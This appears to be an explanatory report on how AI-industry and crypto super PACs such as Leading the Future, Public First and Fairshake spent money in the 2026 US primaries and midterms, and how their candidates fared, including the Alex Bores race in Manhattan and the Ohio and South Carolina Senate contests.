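For the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that the AI groups' ads also often did not mention AI. With money from Leading the Future, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

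The two advertisements could both be true, since a Democrat who opposes Trump and a Republican who supports him can each want a single national AI law. Public First's super PACs also took different positions on Trump for different voters, so the practice is not limited to opponents of AI regulation.

Trump came up in 55% of broadcast television ad airings in congressional races between January 2025 and mid-June 2026, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). The share was over 70% among ads for Republican candidates. Voters would therefore have had trouble telling an ad paid for by an AI investor from one paid for by a candidate or party.

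Some advertisements contain hints of the sponsor's interest. American Mission praised Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China" and promised that Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation". People who follow AI policy would recognise those phrases, but most voters probably took them as ordinary patriotism.

Think Big's campaign against Bores shows that an advertisement's subject can be far from its sponsor's concern. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration agency. In one advertisement quoted by NBC News, a narrator said, "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE". Bores has said he left Palantir because he objected to its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, supported the network running the attack.

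One good reason for a sponsor to avoid its own issue is that most voters care more about other things. Matthew Erickson of the political messaging firm 76Words told Axios that the omission was "a banal fact of how political communications happen". The pro-Israel super PAC United Democracy Project also said very little about Israel when it helped defeat Jamaal Bowman.

The other reason for AI companies to keep quiet about AI is that the subject may be unpopular. The Tribune cited polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities. An advertisement that praised a candidate as a friend of the AI industry could lose that candidate votes. Erickson's explanation, by contrast, would apply even to a popular industry.

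Some AI groups avoid the topic of AI, but Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside Leading the Future's network, bought an advertisement promoting it in the Kansas Senate race. The advertisement warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate the technology "for their benefit".

### Whether voters know enough about the sponsors

Fairshake says it is nonpartisan and wants to elect pro-crypto lawmakers of either party. Leading the Future describes its purpose the same way for AI. By this reasoning, a single-issue group should support candidates who share its position, even if they disagree with each other about nearly everything else. Jesse Hunt, the Leading the Future spokesman, has said that the debate over AI is at an early stage and will develop over future elections, which could explain why the network talks to voters about other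 issues for now.

Critics object that voters cannot consider the sponsor's interest if nobody tells them what it is. White argues that bland names such as Defend American Jobs and Think Big hide the committees' purpose. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* adds that these groups put their business backers' interests above either party or any candidate.

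White cites a Politico poll in which 29% of Americans, the largest group, wrongly named oil and gas as the biggest spender in the midterms. The poll supports the claim that crypto and AI money had attracted little notice. It does not show how people would have voted if they had known more, and few voters could probably rank industries by spending in any year.

Opponents can supply some of the missing information. In New York, Jobs and Democracy, a Public First super PAC, answered the attacks on Bores by telling voters that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. But this group also had a stake in AI policy, and according to the Brennan Center, the super PACs on both sides spent heavily on ads about issues other than AI. In cheaper races, where no rival group pays for a response, voters are less likely to hear about the sponsor.

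Politicians are much better informed than voters. Fairshake publicly announced its campaign against Brown, and any candidate can look up the network's spending in FEC filings. Both networks can therefore leave their industries out of their advertisements and still create the goodwill or fear they want in Congress.

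## How did AI and crypto money fare in the 2026 primaries?

AI and crypto groups won most of the primaries they spent money on, but most of the candidates they backed were likely to win anyway. By the summer, only one of Leading the Future's candidates had lost, and crypto groups had got the result they wanted in about nine primaries out of ten. In competitive primaries, however, more than a third of the crypto money went to the losing side. Leading the Future's record in such races depends almost entirely on how one counts the defeat of Alex Bores in Manhattan.

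### Texas and North Carolina

The first congressional primaries were on March 3. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, had spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas, and $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. All three won their primaries. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the wins all but guaranteed Leading the Future three new allies in Congress, but Buckhout lost the general election in November.

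The two Texas races were never close, as Transformer pointed out. Steinmann and Gober, whom President Trump had endorsed, each won more than half the vote, the share needed to avoid a runoff in Texas. Steinmann took 68%, according to Ellis Insight (2026). The money may have mattered more to Gober, because American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his side and crowded primaries often end in runoffs. Without that money he might have faced a runoff, but he would have entered it with Trump's support.

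Two more of the network's Texas candidates went to runoffs. Jace Yarbrough, on whom American Mission spent almost $130,000, became the nominee when the runner-up withdrew, The Texas Tribune reported. Tom Sell, the Lubbock candidate, must have won his runoff in May. By CNBC's later count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two had yet to run and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost.

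In the closest of these early contests, the rival Public First network spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, against Nida Allam, a county commissioner to Foushee's left. According to Bloomberg Government's *First House Primaries Rattle Incumbents, Tee Up Runoff Elections* (2026), Foushee led by 49.2% to 48.2% the morning after the primary, a margin of just over 1,000 votes. When Allam conceded, she said the AI lobby had "just bought its first seat in Congress", as quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

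Allam had a better case than most losing candidates who blame outside money, because an advertising campaign of that size could easily have moved 1,000 votes in a House primary. But the money came from the side that favours stronger AI safeguards, so Foushee's win did not advance Leading the Future's agenda. Public First did less well in Texas that night, where the three candidates it supported, Colin Allred, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, all went to runoffs.

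### Illinois

Illinois held its primaries on March 17, with an unusual number of open seats. Associated Press reporter Matt Brown (2026) found in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* that AI and crypto groups lost more often than they won. In *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective*, White counted $14.2 million in spending by crypto groups, including $12.8 million spent trying to stop two Democrats who won.

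One of the two was Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, running for the Senate seat Dick Durbin was leaving. Fairshake spent about $10 million against her, as much as it had spent against Katie Porter in California two years earlier. She still beat two members of the House, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly.

Porter had no wealthy backer when she faced the crypto advertisements, but Stratton had Governor JB Pritzker. He helped fund a super PAC that spent at least $12.2 million supporting her, according to Roll Call (2026), and the Associated Press (2026) found that outside spending as a whole strongly favoured her. However, Krishnamoorthi's campaign spent nearly $29 million on its own advertising. Counting that money, Stratton's side was probably still outspent, so Pritzker's super PAC did not simply outbid the crypto industry. Endorsements from Pritzker and Tammy Duckworth, the state's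 other senator, may have helped Stratton as much as the advertisements did.

The other Democrat was La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported state laws regulating AI and crypto. Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against Ford in Chicago's 7th District, and at least four other groups spent against him or for his opponents. Ford, endorsed by the retiring congressman, Danny Davis, won.

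In the 2nd District, the crypto and AI super PACs focused on different candidates. Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, a state legislator who had backed crypto regulation. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $1.43 million supporting Jackson, according to the Guardrails Alliance (2026), the super PAC that some OpenAI employees support. Jobs and Democracy, a Public First super PAC, spent about $1 million attacking Jackson. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, beat both Peters and Jackson.

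Neither result is much evidence of what the advertising achieved. Peters had been polling third and finished with 12%, so Fairshake was opposing a candidate who was already losing. Jackson was a former congressman with a famous name, but he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, which gave voters a reason to reject him unrelated to AI. Public First did get the outcome it wanted, which was for anyone but Jackson to win.

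Leading the Future's winning candidate in Illinois was Melissa Bean, another former member of Congress trying to return. Think Big spent $1.14 million on her campaign in the 8th District. She also had crypto money and Duckworth's endorsement, and was already leading the polls, so it is difficult to give any one supporter much credit.

Fairshake's parent committee did not lose a primary in 2024, when it opposed Porter, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, but its party arms lost several, including the $4.0 million effort for Dan Helmer in Virginia. The American Prospect (2026) therefore overstated the record when it wrote that Fairshake had not lost a single primary that year and presented Illinois as the end of a perfect run. Illinois was more expensive and more embarrassing than the 2024 losses, but crypto groups could afford it. White calculated that the whole Illinois campaign had used less than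 6% of their cash.

### The spring primaries

After Illinois, Leading the Future returned to safer races. Fox News reported that the group would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in reliably Republican House districts: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan. He had not endorsed anyone in Kingston's district, where the incumbent was leaving, so the money had more chance of making a difference there.

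The Democrats the network endorsed were often incumbents. Valerie Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey both won their primaries soon after its endorsement, according to Gizmodo. Few incumbents lose primaries, so both would probably have won without its help.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

New York's 12th District covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It is overwhelmingly Democratic, so the primary on June 23 would almost certainly decide who replaced Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. The two leading candidates, Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, were both members of the state Assembly. The others included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking Trump.

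Bores was a computer engineer before he entered politics. In the Assembly he led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Leading the Future accepted the weaker version that became law but kept calling his views extreme, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

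Bores could be expected to seek federal rules in Congress as strict as his first draft for New York, but the attack on him also served as a warning. According to Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, the warning was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without consulting the industry will become a target (Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores used the same idea in his campaign, telling supporters that powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

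One of Think Big's early advertisements argued that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", as quoted by WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Other advertisements attacked Alex Bores's past job at Palantir over the company's work for ICE. This attack was better suited to a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where few voters were likely to object to a state AI safety law.

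By mid-February, Think Big had spent $1.1 million. Public First then entered the race with $450,000 for Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Other groups favouring AI safeguards joined in, and Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Larsen said the decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who wanted regulation.

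Bores's opponents used this help against him. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said Anthropic and its investors were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Rival candidates made similar accusations in debates. Schlossberg told Bores he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores had presented himself as the target of big technology money, which became harder to do once he was also benefiting from it more than any other candidate in the race.

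### How much the two sides spent on Bores

Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars. The table shows four, from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Sledge, Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), and AInauten's *The $27 million Al proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarises an article in The Verge.

| Account | For Bores (millions) | Against Bores (millions) | Together (millions) |
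|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | About $13 | About $8 | About $21 |
| Sledge | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3 |
| Sataua | About $15 | Over $8.1 | About $23 |
| AInauten | $19.26 | $8.15 | $27.41 |

The accounts agree on the spending against Bores, which all came from Think Big, but differ on the spending for him because several committees supported him and only some belonged to Public First. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists two others, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, alongside Jobs and Democracy.

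Sledge counted only the two main networks. Subtracting the $8.15 million spent on the attack from his $21.3 million total leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, which matches the figure in NOTUS. The $19.26 million total covers every group on Bores's side, so the other groups must have spent about $6 million. Sataua attributes $15 million to Public First, which is nearly $2 million more than Sledge's figures imply and may include some of the allied groups' money.

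Together, Bores's supporters therefore outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and Public First alone outspent it by about 1.6 to one. Neither ratio includes the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent on Lasher. With that money and smaller sums from other groups, outside spending passed $40 million, more than in any other House primary of the cycle.

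### Whether the attack on Bores worked

Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and Schlossberg came a distant third. The attacks decided the race if they moved slightly more than 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, which is quite possible given that $8 million was concentrated on a single district. Polls just before the vote had them about level. NOTUS described the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

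But Lasher had other advantages. He had once worked for both Nadler and Bloomberg, and both endorsed him, as did many of the district's influential Democratic clubs, Nichols (2026) reported in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*. Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him too. Rogelberg reported that Lasher had been expected to beat Bores. With the retiring congressman's endorsement and $10 million of advertising in his favor, he could have won without any help from the AI industry.

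Some of Bores's allies argue that the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved. He credited the backlash with carrying Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also noted that the network did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked Vlasto about it, he said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework.

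The low starting point is weak evidence, since little-known candidates in crowded primaries usually start there and the better ones rise as voters learn their names. Larsen's statement is stronger evidence, because it shows that the threat to Bores brought in at least some of the money that later supported him. The attack also made him nationally known. Each advertisement may have lost Bores votes while the attack campaign as a whole gained him more through the money and attention it attracted. Public First existed to oppose Leading the Future and might have supported him anyway, but it would probably have spent less if its rival had ignored the race.

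Even if the attack defeated Bores, it did not give the industry a friendlier congressman. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said a week earlier that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's own side would win either way.

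Carson was hedging before a race his group might lose, and Public First clearly preferred Bores, since it spent $13 million on him. Kovacevich said the group wanted to claim credit for electing a vocal champion of AI regulation. Bores knew the subject better than almost any other candidate and would probably have focused on it in Congress, whereas Lasher campaigned mainly on housing, affordability and opposition to Trump. Leading the Future may therefore have kept out a more active opponent. It spent $8 million on the race, a third of its total spending by that night, but the seat still went to Lasher, who had supported the same law as Bores.

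On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and critic of the industry, won a primary for the state Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency, and he made AI super PACs and technology billionaires a theme of his campaign. His race was much smaller and less expensive than the one in Manhattan, but his win suggests that a Republican could also defy the industry, and even the president's policy on it, without losing a primary.

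### Crypto's record in competitive primaries

White found that crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million (64%) supported winners or opposed losers. The main winners were Andy Barr and Barry Moore, Republicans running for the Senate in Kentucky and Alabama, and three Democrats running for the House: Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia.

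The three largest losses were all attempts to defeat a Democrat. Crypto groups spent $10.3 million against Stratton, $2.5 million against Ford and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida's 24th District. Together these make up about five sixths of the money that went to the losing side. Fairshake had built its reputation partly on the defeats of Porter, Bowman and Bush in 2024. In the 2026 primaries its attacks mostly failed, though the candidates it supported usually won. This may be because Bowman and Bush were already in serious trouble when Fairshake began opposing them, while Stratton and Ford had the support of powerful Democrats in their state.

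White's breakdown also shows that the crypto groups' record looks better when safer races are included. The groups spent another $28.1 million in 49 primaries where they supported favourites, all of whom won. Adding these races to the competitive ones raises the share of money spent on the winning side from 64% to 77%, and the groups' wins from 11 of 17 races to 60 of 66.

### The same figure for Leading the Future

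A comparable figure for Leading the Future depends on which of its primaries count as competitive. A reasonable list includes the campaign against Bores, the campaigns for Jackson and Bean in Illinois, Sell's runoff in Texas and Kingston's open primary in Georgia. The network spent about $12.3 million on these five, roughly half of the $24 million it had spent by the night of the New York primary. The total may be slightly low because the amounts for Sell and Kingston were counted before their contests ended.

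| Share of primary money on the winning side | Crypto groups | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| All primaries | 77% | About 94% |
| Competitive primaries | 64% | About 88% |
| Competitive primaries without the most expensive one | 81% | About 65% |

The crypto groups spent the most on Stratton's race, and Leading the Future spent the most on Bores's. Without those two races, crypto's record looks much better and Leading the Future's looks much worse. If the Bores race counts as a failure because a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act won it, only about 22% of Leading the Future's money in competitive primaries achieved its purpose. The true share is somewhere between 22% and 88%, depending on whether the network aimed to stop Bores or to change how the district's representative would vote on AI.

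The groups on the other side did badly by the same measure. They had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, according to figures Rogelberg took from Transformer, and more than two thirds of it had gone to Bores, who lost. Public First spent about an eighth as much on Foushee, who won narrowly, as it did on Bores.

White's *Election results* page combines the AI and crypto groups, including those that opposed each other. The groups spent money on primaries for 88 of the seats on the ballot in November, and the spending achieved its goal in 80 of them, or 91%. But White calculated that only 72% of the $133.8 million went to the winning side. The groups tended to win the cheaper races and lost several of the expensive ones.

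## How did the money fare in the November 2026 election?

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026, taking Republican Senate seats in Ohio, South Carolina, Texas, Iowa, Kansas and Maine. The AI and crypto industries had each put most of their general election money behind Republicans. About three quarters of the crypto groups' general election spending went to races they lost, and nearly all of that was in Ohio. Leading the Future spent far less, mostly on safe seats, and lost the one competitive race where it spent heavily.

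Many other Republican donors also fared badly. *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million and had almost nothing left after "landslide Republican losses." *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) describes the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) cites voters' anger over data centers as another cause.

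### What crypto groups spent, and how much of it lost

Counts of the crypto industry's total spending for the cycle range from about $168 million to $176 million. PaidForPolitics has the lowest, $168.1 million, based on five committees' filings through November 11. White counts about $170 million. The two agree almost exactly on the Fairshake network, so the difference must come from smaller groups. For example, White includes a PAC linked to Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, which PaidForPolitics does not list. Neither total includes money that crypto groups gave to other political committees, which PaidForPolitics puts at $70 million.

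The figures below follow White's count because it separates the general election from the primaries, and competitive races from safer ones.

| Crypto spending in the general election | Races | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost, in competitive races or on underdogs | 7 | $69.5 |
| Won, in competitive races or on underdogs | 1 | $13.5 |
| Won, on favourites | 31 | $10.4 |
| No result by November 13 | 1 | $0.15 |

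More than nine tenths of the money crypto groups spent on the losing side went to the Ohio Senate race. In all other races, they spent roughly $5.5 million on the losing side and $23.9 million on the winning side. The industry did so badly in November mainly because it had spent so much on one Senate seat.

### Ohio

Sherrod Brown was running against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in a special election for the seat JD Vance gave up to become vice president. Crypto groups spent about $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown, according to Grigera Naón. The industry had never spent as much on a single race, and White found that the total was nearly five times what crypto groups spent on any other race in the cycle.

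Brown won. The Fairshake network had spent $56.6 million of the total, about 40% more than it spent to help Bernie Moreno beat Brown in 2024. The other $7 million or so came from Digital Freedom Fund, the Winklevoss twins' super PAC, which put most of its money for the cycle into Ohio.

### The other competitive races for crypto

Fairshake also lost two House Republicans who worked on financial legislation. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin's 1st District chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, so he had more direct influence over crypto bills than almost any other member. Crypto groups spent $1.9 million supporting him and opposing his Democratic challenger, Mitchell Berman, but Berman won.

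Bill Huizenga, who had once competed to lead the House Financial Services Committee, represented Michigan's 4th District. The network spent $1.5 million supporting him over the cycle, according to PaidForPolitics. His race was too close to call the morning after the election, but on November 13 White listed it among Fairshake's defeats. The network spent $58.6 million on the three races it lost, all but about $2 million of it in Ohio.

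The network's one success in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where Republican senator Pete Ricketts beat Dan Osborn, an independent, by 50.3% to 43.7%. The result kept a crypto ally on the Senate Banking Committee. The $13.5 million the network spent opposing Osborn could have helped, but it would have had to move a lot of votes to decide a race that Ricketts won by more than six points.

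Crypto groups outside the Fairshake network lost three more Senate races, all for Republicans:

- In Texas, Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton. Digital Freedom Fund supported Paxton late in the race, and another group, Fellowship PAC, had helped him in his primary runoff. Crypto spending on the contest came to $1.4 million.
- In Michigan, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers, for whom the PAC linked to Lummis spent $810,000.
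- In Iowa, Democrat Josh Turek beat Ashley Hinson, for whom Digital Freedom Fund spent $700,000.

These sums were small for Senate races, and none of the three defeats is strong evidence about Fairshake's judgment. But the newer groups had backed only or mainly Republicans, so they had few Democratic winners to offset the losses.

Alabama Democrat Shomari Figures beat Republican Rhett Marques to keep his redrawn seat. Crypto groups had helped elect Figures in 2024 and then opposed him.

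### What crypto's primary money bought by November

Crypto groups had spent $30.8 million on winners in competitive primaries, and White found that $29.2 million of it had supported candidates or outcomes that also prevailed in November. Andy Barr, for instance, won Mitch McConnell's old seat in Kentucky after crypto groups spent nearly $8 million on him in the primary.

The three Democrats whom Fairshake's network had spent the most trying to stop in the primaries, Juliana Stratton, La Shawn Ford and Oliver Gilbert, all won in November. White added the money spent against them to the network's general election losses and calculated that about half of its $154.5 million had gone to the losing side.

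Fairshake did back some Democrats in the autumn. PaidForPolitics lists about $1 million each for three House members: Janelle Bynum of Oregon, Derek Tran of California and Steven Horsford of Nevada. In 2024 Fairshake had supported the Republicans whom Bynum and Tran defeated, Lori Chavez-DeRemer and Michelle Steel. It had similarly bought advertising for Suhas Subramanyam after he defeated its candidate in Virginia. White did not count the Bynum, Tran or Horsford races as competitive, and every favourite that Fairshake backed won.

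### Leading the Future's retreat

The AI groups had already done their biggest spending by July, when Leading the Future still had $31.5 million and Axios suggested that the biggest spending might lie ahead. By October 26 the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it had $34 million in cash at its latest filing, according to Sledge. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

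The network therefore spent only slightly more on the entire general election than the $8.16 million it had spent against Alex Bores in one Manhattan primary. Crypto groups spent about nine times as much on the general election.

Public First pulled back too. Sledge found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, mostly in races where the outcome was in doubt. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which would decide which party controlled Congress.

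Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and how much people resent AI in general. If he is right, the networks withdrew because their support had become a liability. Their retreat followed a summer of growing anger, which fits this explanation.

Leading the Future also had reason to be careful with its money, because it had received no large donation since February and could not count on replacing what it spent. Fairshake had also saved money for its next cycle, but only after a much larger campaign that gave lawmakers more reason to remember it.

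### South Carolina

The Senate race in South Carolina was the exception to the retreat. Senator Lindsey Graham died on July 11, and the governor appointed Graham's sister Darline, a political newcomer, to serve out his term. She then ran for a full term with Trump's endorsement and beat Representative Ralph Norman in a Republican runoff in August, according to WNYC's *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina*.

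Supporting Darline Graham looked like another safe investment at that point. Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) called her the heavy favourite against the Democratic nominee, pediatrician Annie Andrews, and noted that Democrats had not won a Senate election in the state since 1998. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, had also supported her brother for the seat before his death.

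By late October the race had become unexpectedly close. The data center industry was spending on an election for the first time, and its first goal was to elect Graham, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026). The money came through Building the Future, the data center super PAC in Leading the Future's network. American Mission had spent about $1.2 million on Graham by early October, so well over half of the network's spending for her came in the last month, when the network knew the race was competitive.

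Andrews beat Graham by 51.1% to 46.7%. Sataua reported that Andrews had used the industry's support for Graham against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". It is hard to know whether the nickname cost Graham many votes, but it gave Andrews a response to the advertising that she might not have had if the network had a blander name and purpose.

The AI money was large, but Graham had other substantial outside help. One Republican super PAC put in $5 million, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million*, about as much as the AI network's two committees combined.

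### Why the figures for Graham differ

White put AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Sataua put it at $4,801,981. Both figures come from White's tracker and were published the morning after the election. Neither writer explains the difference of about $700,000.

The most likely reason is timing. Much of the money came late, and White's article may have used a total from before the tracker included the last reports. If so, the larger figure is more complete.

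Money for Lindsey Graham is less likely to explain the gap. The tracker, Tech Influence Watch, lists the $374,286 that American Mission spent supporting him separately from the money for his sister, and combining the two would account for only about half of the gap. Combining them does seem to explain a third figure, the $5.2 million for Graham on Citation Needed's page about the network, because $4.8 million for Darline plus $374,286 for Lindsey is almost exactly that.

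### Montana, North Carolina and Florida

In Montana's 1st District, American Mission spent $590,428 supporting Republican Aaron Flint. The district had looked reliably Republican when the network endorsed him, but he conceded to Democrat Sam Forstag, who led 51.5% to 45.7%. Backing likely winners is riskier in a year when one party's support collapses, because seats that seem safe in spring can be competitive by November.

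In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, spent $612,000 against her. Buckhout conceded to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, who led 50.1% to 46.8%.

Florida's 25th District was a direct contest between the two main AI networks. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $259,574 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz by Sataua's count, or $310,000 by CNBC's. Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of Public First, spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, the Republican challenger. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4% with about a third as much AI money behind him, but he was also an incumbent Democrat in a very good year for his party.

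### The AI groups' separate records

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, Sataua reported, using data from White's tracker. Some of the groups were trying to defeat each other's candidates, so treating the total as one industry's investment is misleading, and the table lists them separately. The amounts come from Sataua and White, and some include money spent in primaries.

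| AI group | Race | Spending | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Leading the Future | Montana 1st | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | No |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | No |
| Leading the Future | Florida 25th | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Yes |
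| Public First | Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | No |
| Public First | Florida 25th | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | No |
| Public First | Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Yes |
| Guardrails Alliance | North Carolina 1st | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Yes |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
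| Alliance for a Better Future | Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | No |

Only about 4% of Leading the Future's money in these four races went to a winner, compared with about a third of Public First's. That was still a poor result for Public First, given that its ads favoured the side of the AI debate that the public seemed to prefer. Its losses in Alabama and Florida came from supporting Republicans against sitting Democrats.

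Public First's best result was in Colorado's 8th District, where Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back, the super PAC funded by Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen, had also spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary. White points out that AI groups opposed to stricter rules would hardly count Rutinel's win as theirs.

Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group outside both networks, was on the losing side in all three Senate races in the table. It also advertised in Kansas, where AI groups spent $81,000 supporting Senator Roger Marshall. Marshall lost to Democrat Adam Hamilton.

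Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats, which are not in the table. White found that AI and crypto groups won all the races they "were always going to win". Leading the Future can therefore expect some friendly new members in Congress and goodwill from incumbents, regardless of what happened in South Carolina.

### What the industries and their critics made of it

Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately in 2024 but said much less when he won. White recounts that a spokesman instead told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, which the newsletter called "a roughly 92% success rate". That figure is close to White's own count, but it counts a $100,000 purchase for a safe incumbent the same as $56.6 million in Ohio.

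White concluded that crypto and AI had lost the midterms, and that Fairshake's supposed dominance, which many lawmakers feared, was "significantly diminished". Grigera Naón largely agreed but gave the industry more credit for Nebraska and Kentucky, where it kept one ally in the Senate and gained another. Fairshake's figure and White's verdict can both be right because the network won most of its races but spent about half of its money on the ones it lost.

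The harshest verdict on the AI side came from Leading the Future's competitor Public First, which called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. That description fits the South Carolina result, but Public First had an obvious interest in making its rival look beaten. In Sataua's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost.

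Leading the Future could use its remaining $20 million to continue in 2028, and its spokesman expects the AI debate to develop over several elections. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

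## Does super PAC spending change who wins?

Super PAC advertising probably decides a few close primaries and very few general elections. A network's win rate cannot show which ones, because it depends mostly on which candidates the network chose to back. Researchers got better evidence by comparing similar voters exposed to different amounts of campaigning. They found small effects in general elections and larger ones where voters know little about the candidates.

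### Fairshake's win rates

Fairshake's spokesman counted 86 wins in 93 races in 2026. White sorted the races by how likely Fairshake's side was to win beforehand.

| Count | Won | Entered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, races where Fairshake's candidate was favoured | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| White, competitive races | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| White, all races | 84 | 92 | 91% |
| Fairshake, all races | 86 | 93 | 92% |

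White counts one fewer race and two fewer wins than Fairshake does. The difference hardly matters, because Fairshake's side was expected to win four fifths of the races. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its win rate would still have been 80%.

If Fairshake's advertisements had never changed a vote, its candidates would still have won the 74 uncompetitive races and, if the 18 competitive races were even contests, about nine of those. That makes 83 wins out of 92, or 90%. Fairshake's candidates won 84. The chance of winning ten or more of 18 even contests by luck is about 41%, so the ten competitive wins are not evidence of skill or influence.

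Many of Fairshake's payments were around $100,000 and supported incumbents in districts that their party had long dominated, where a serious challenge was unlikely even without the money. In a few primaries, though, its support may have made the seat safe by discouraging challengers.

The 91% win rate that Fairshake claimed for 2024 has the same weakness. White recounts that Fairshake presented it as proof that "the voters last year were clear". The figure also seems to leave out the primaries. Five House members whom Fairshake supported lost that November, and at least four of the network's candidates had already lost primaries. With nine losses, a 91% win rate would require about 100 races, whereas five losses would fit a total of 53 to 58.

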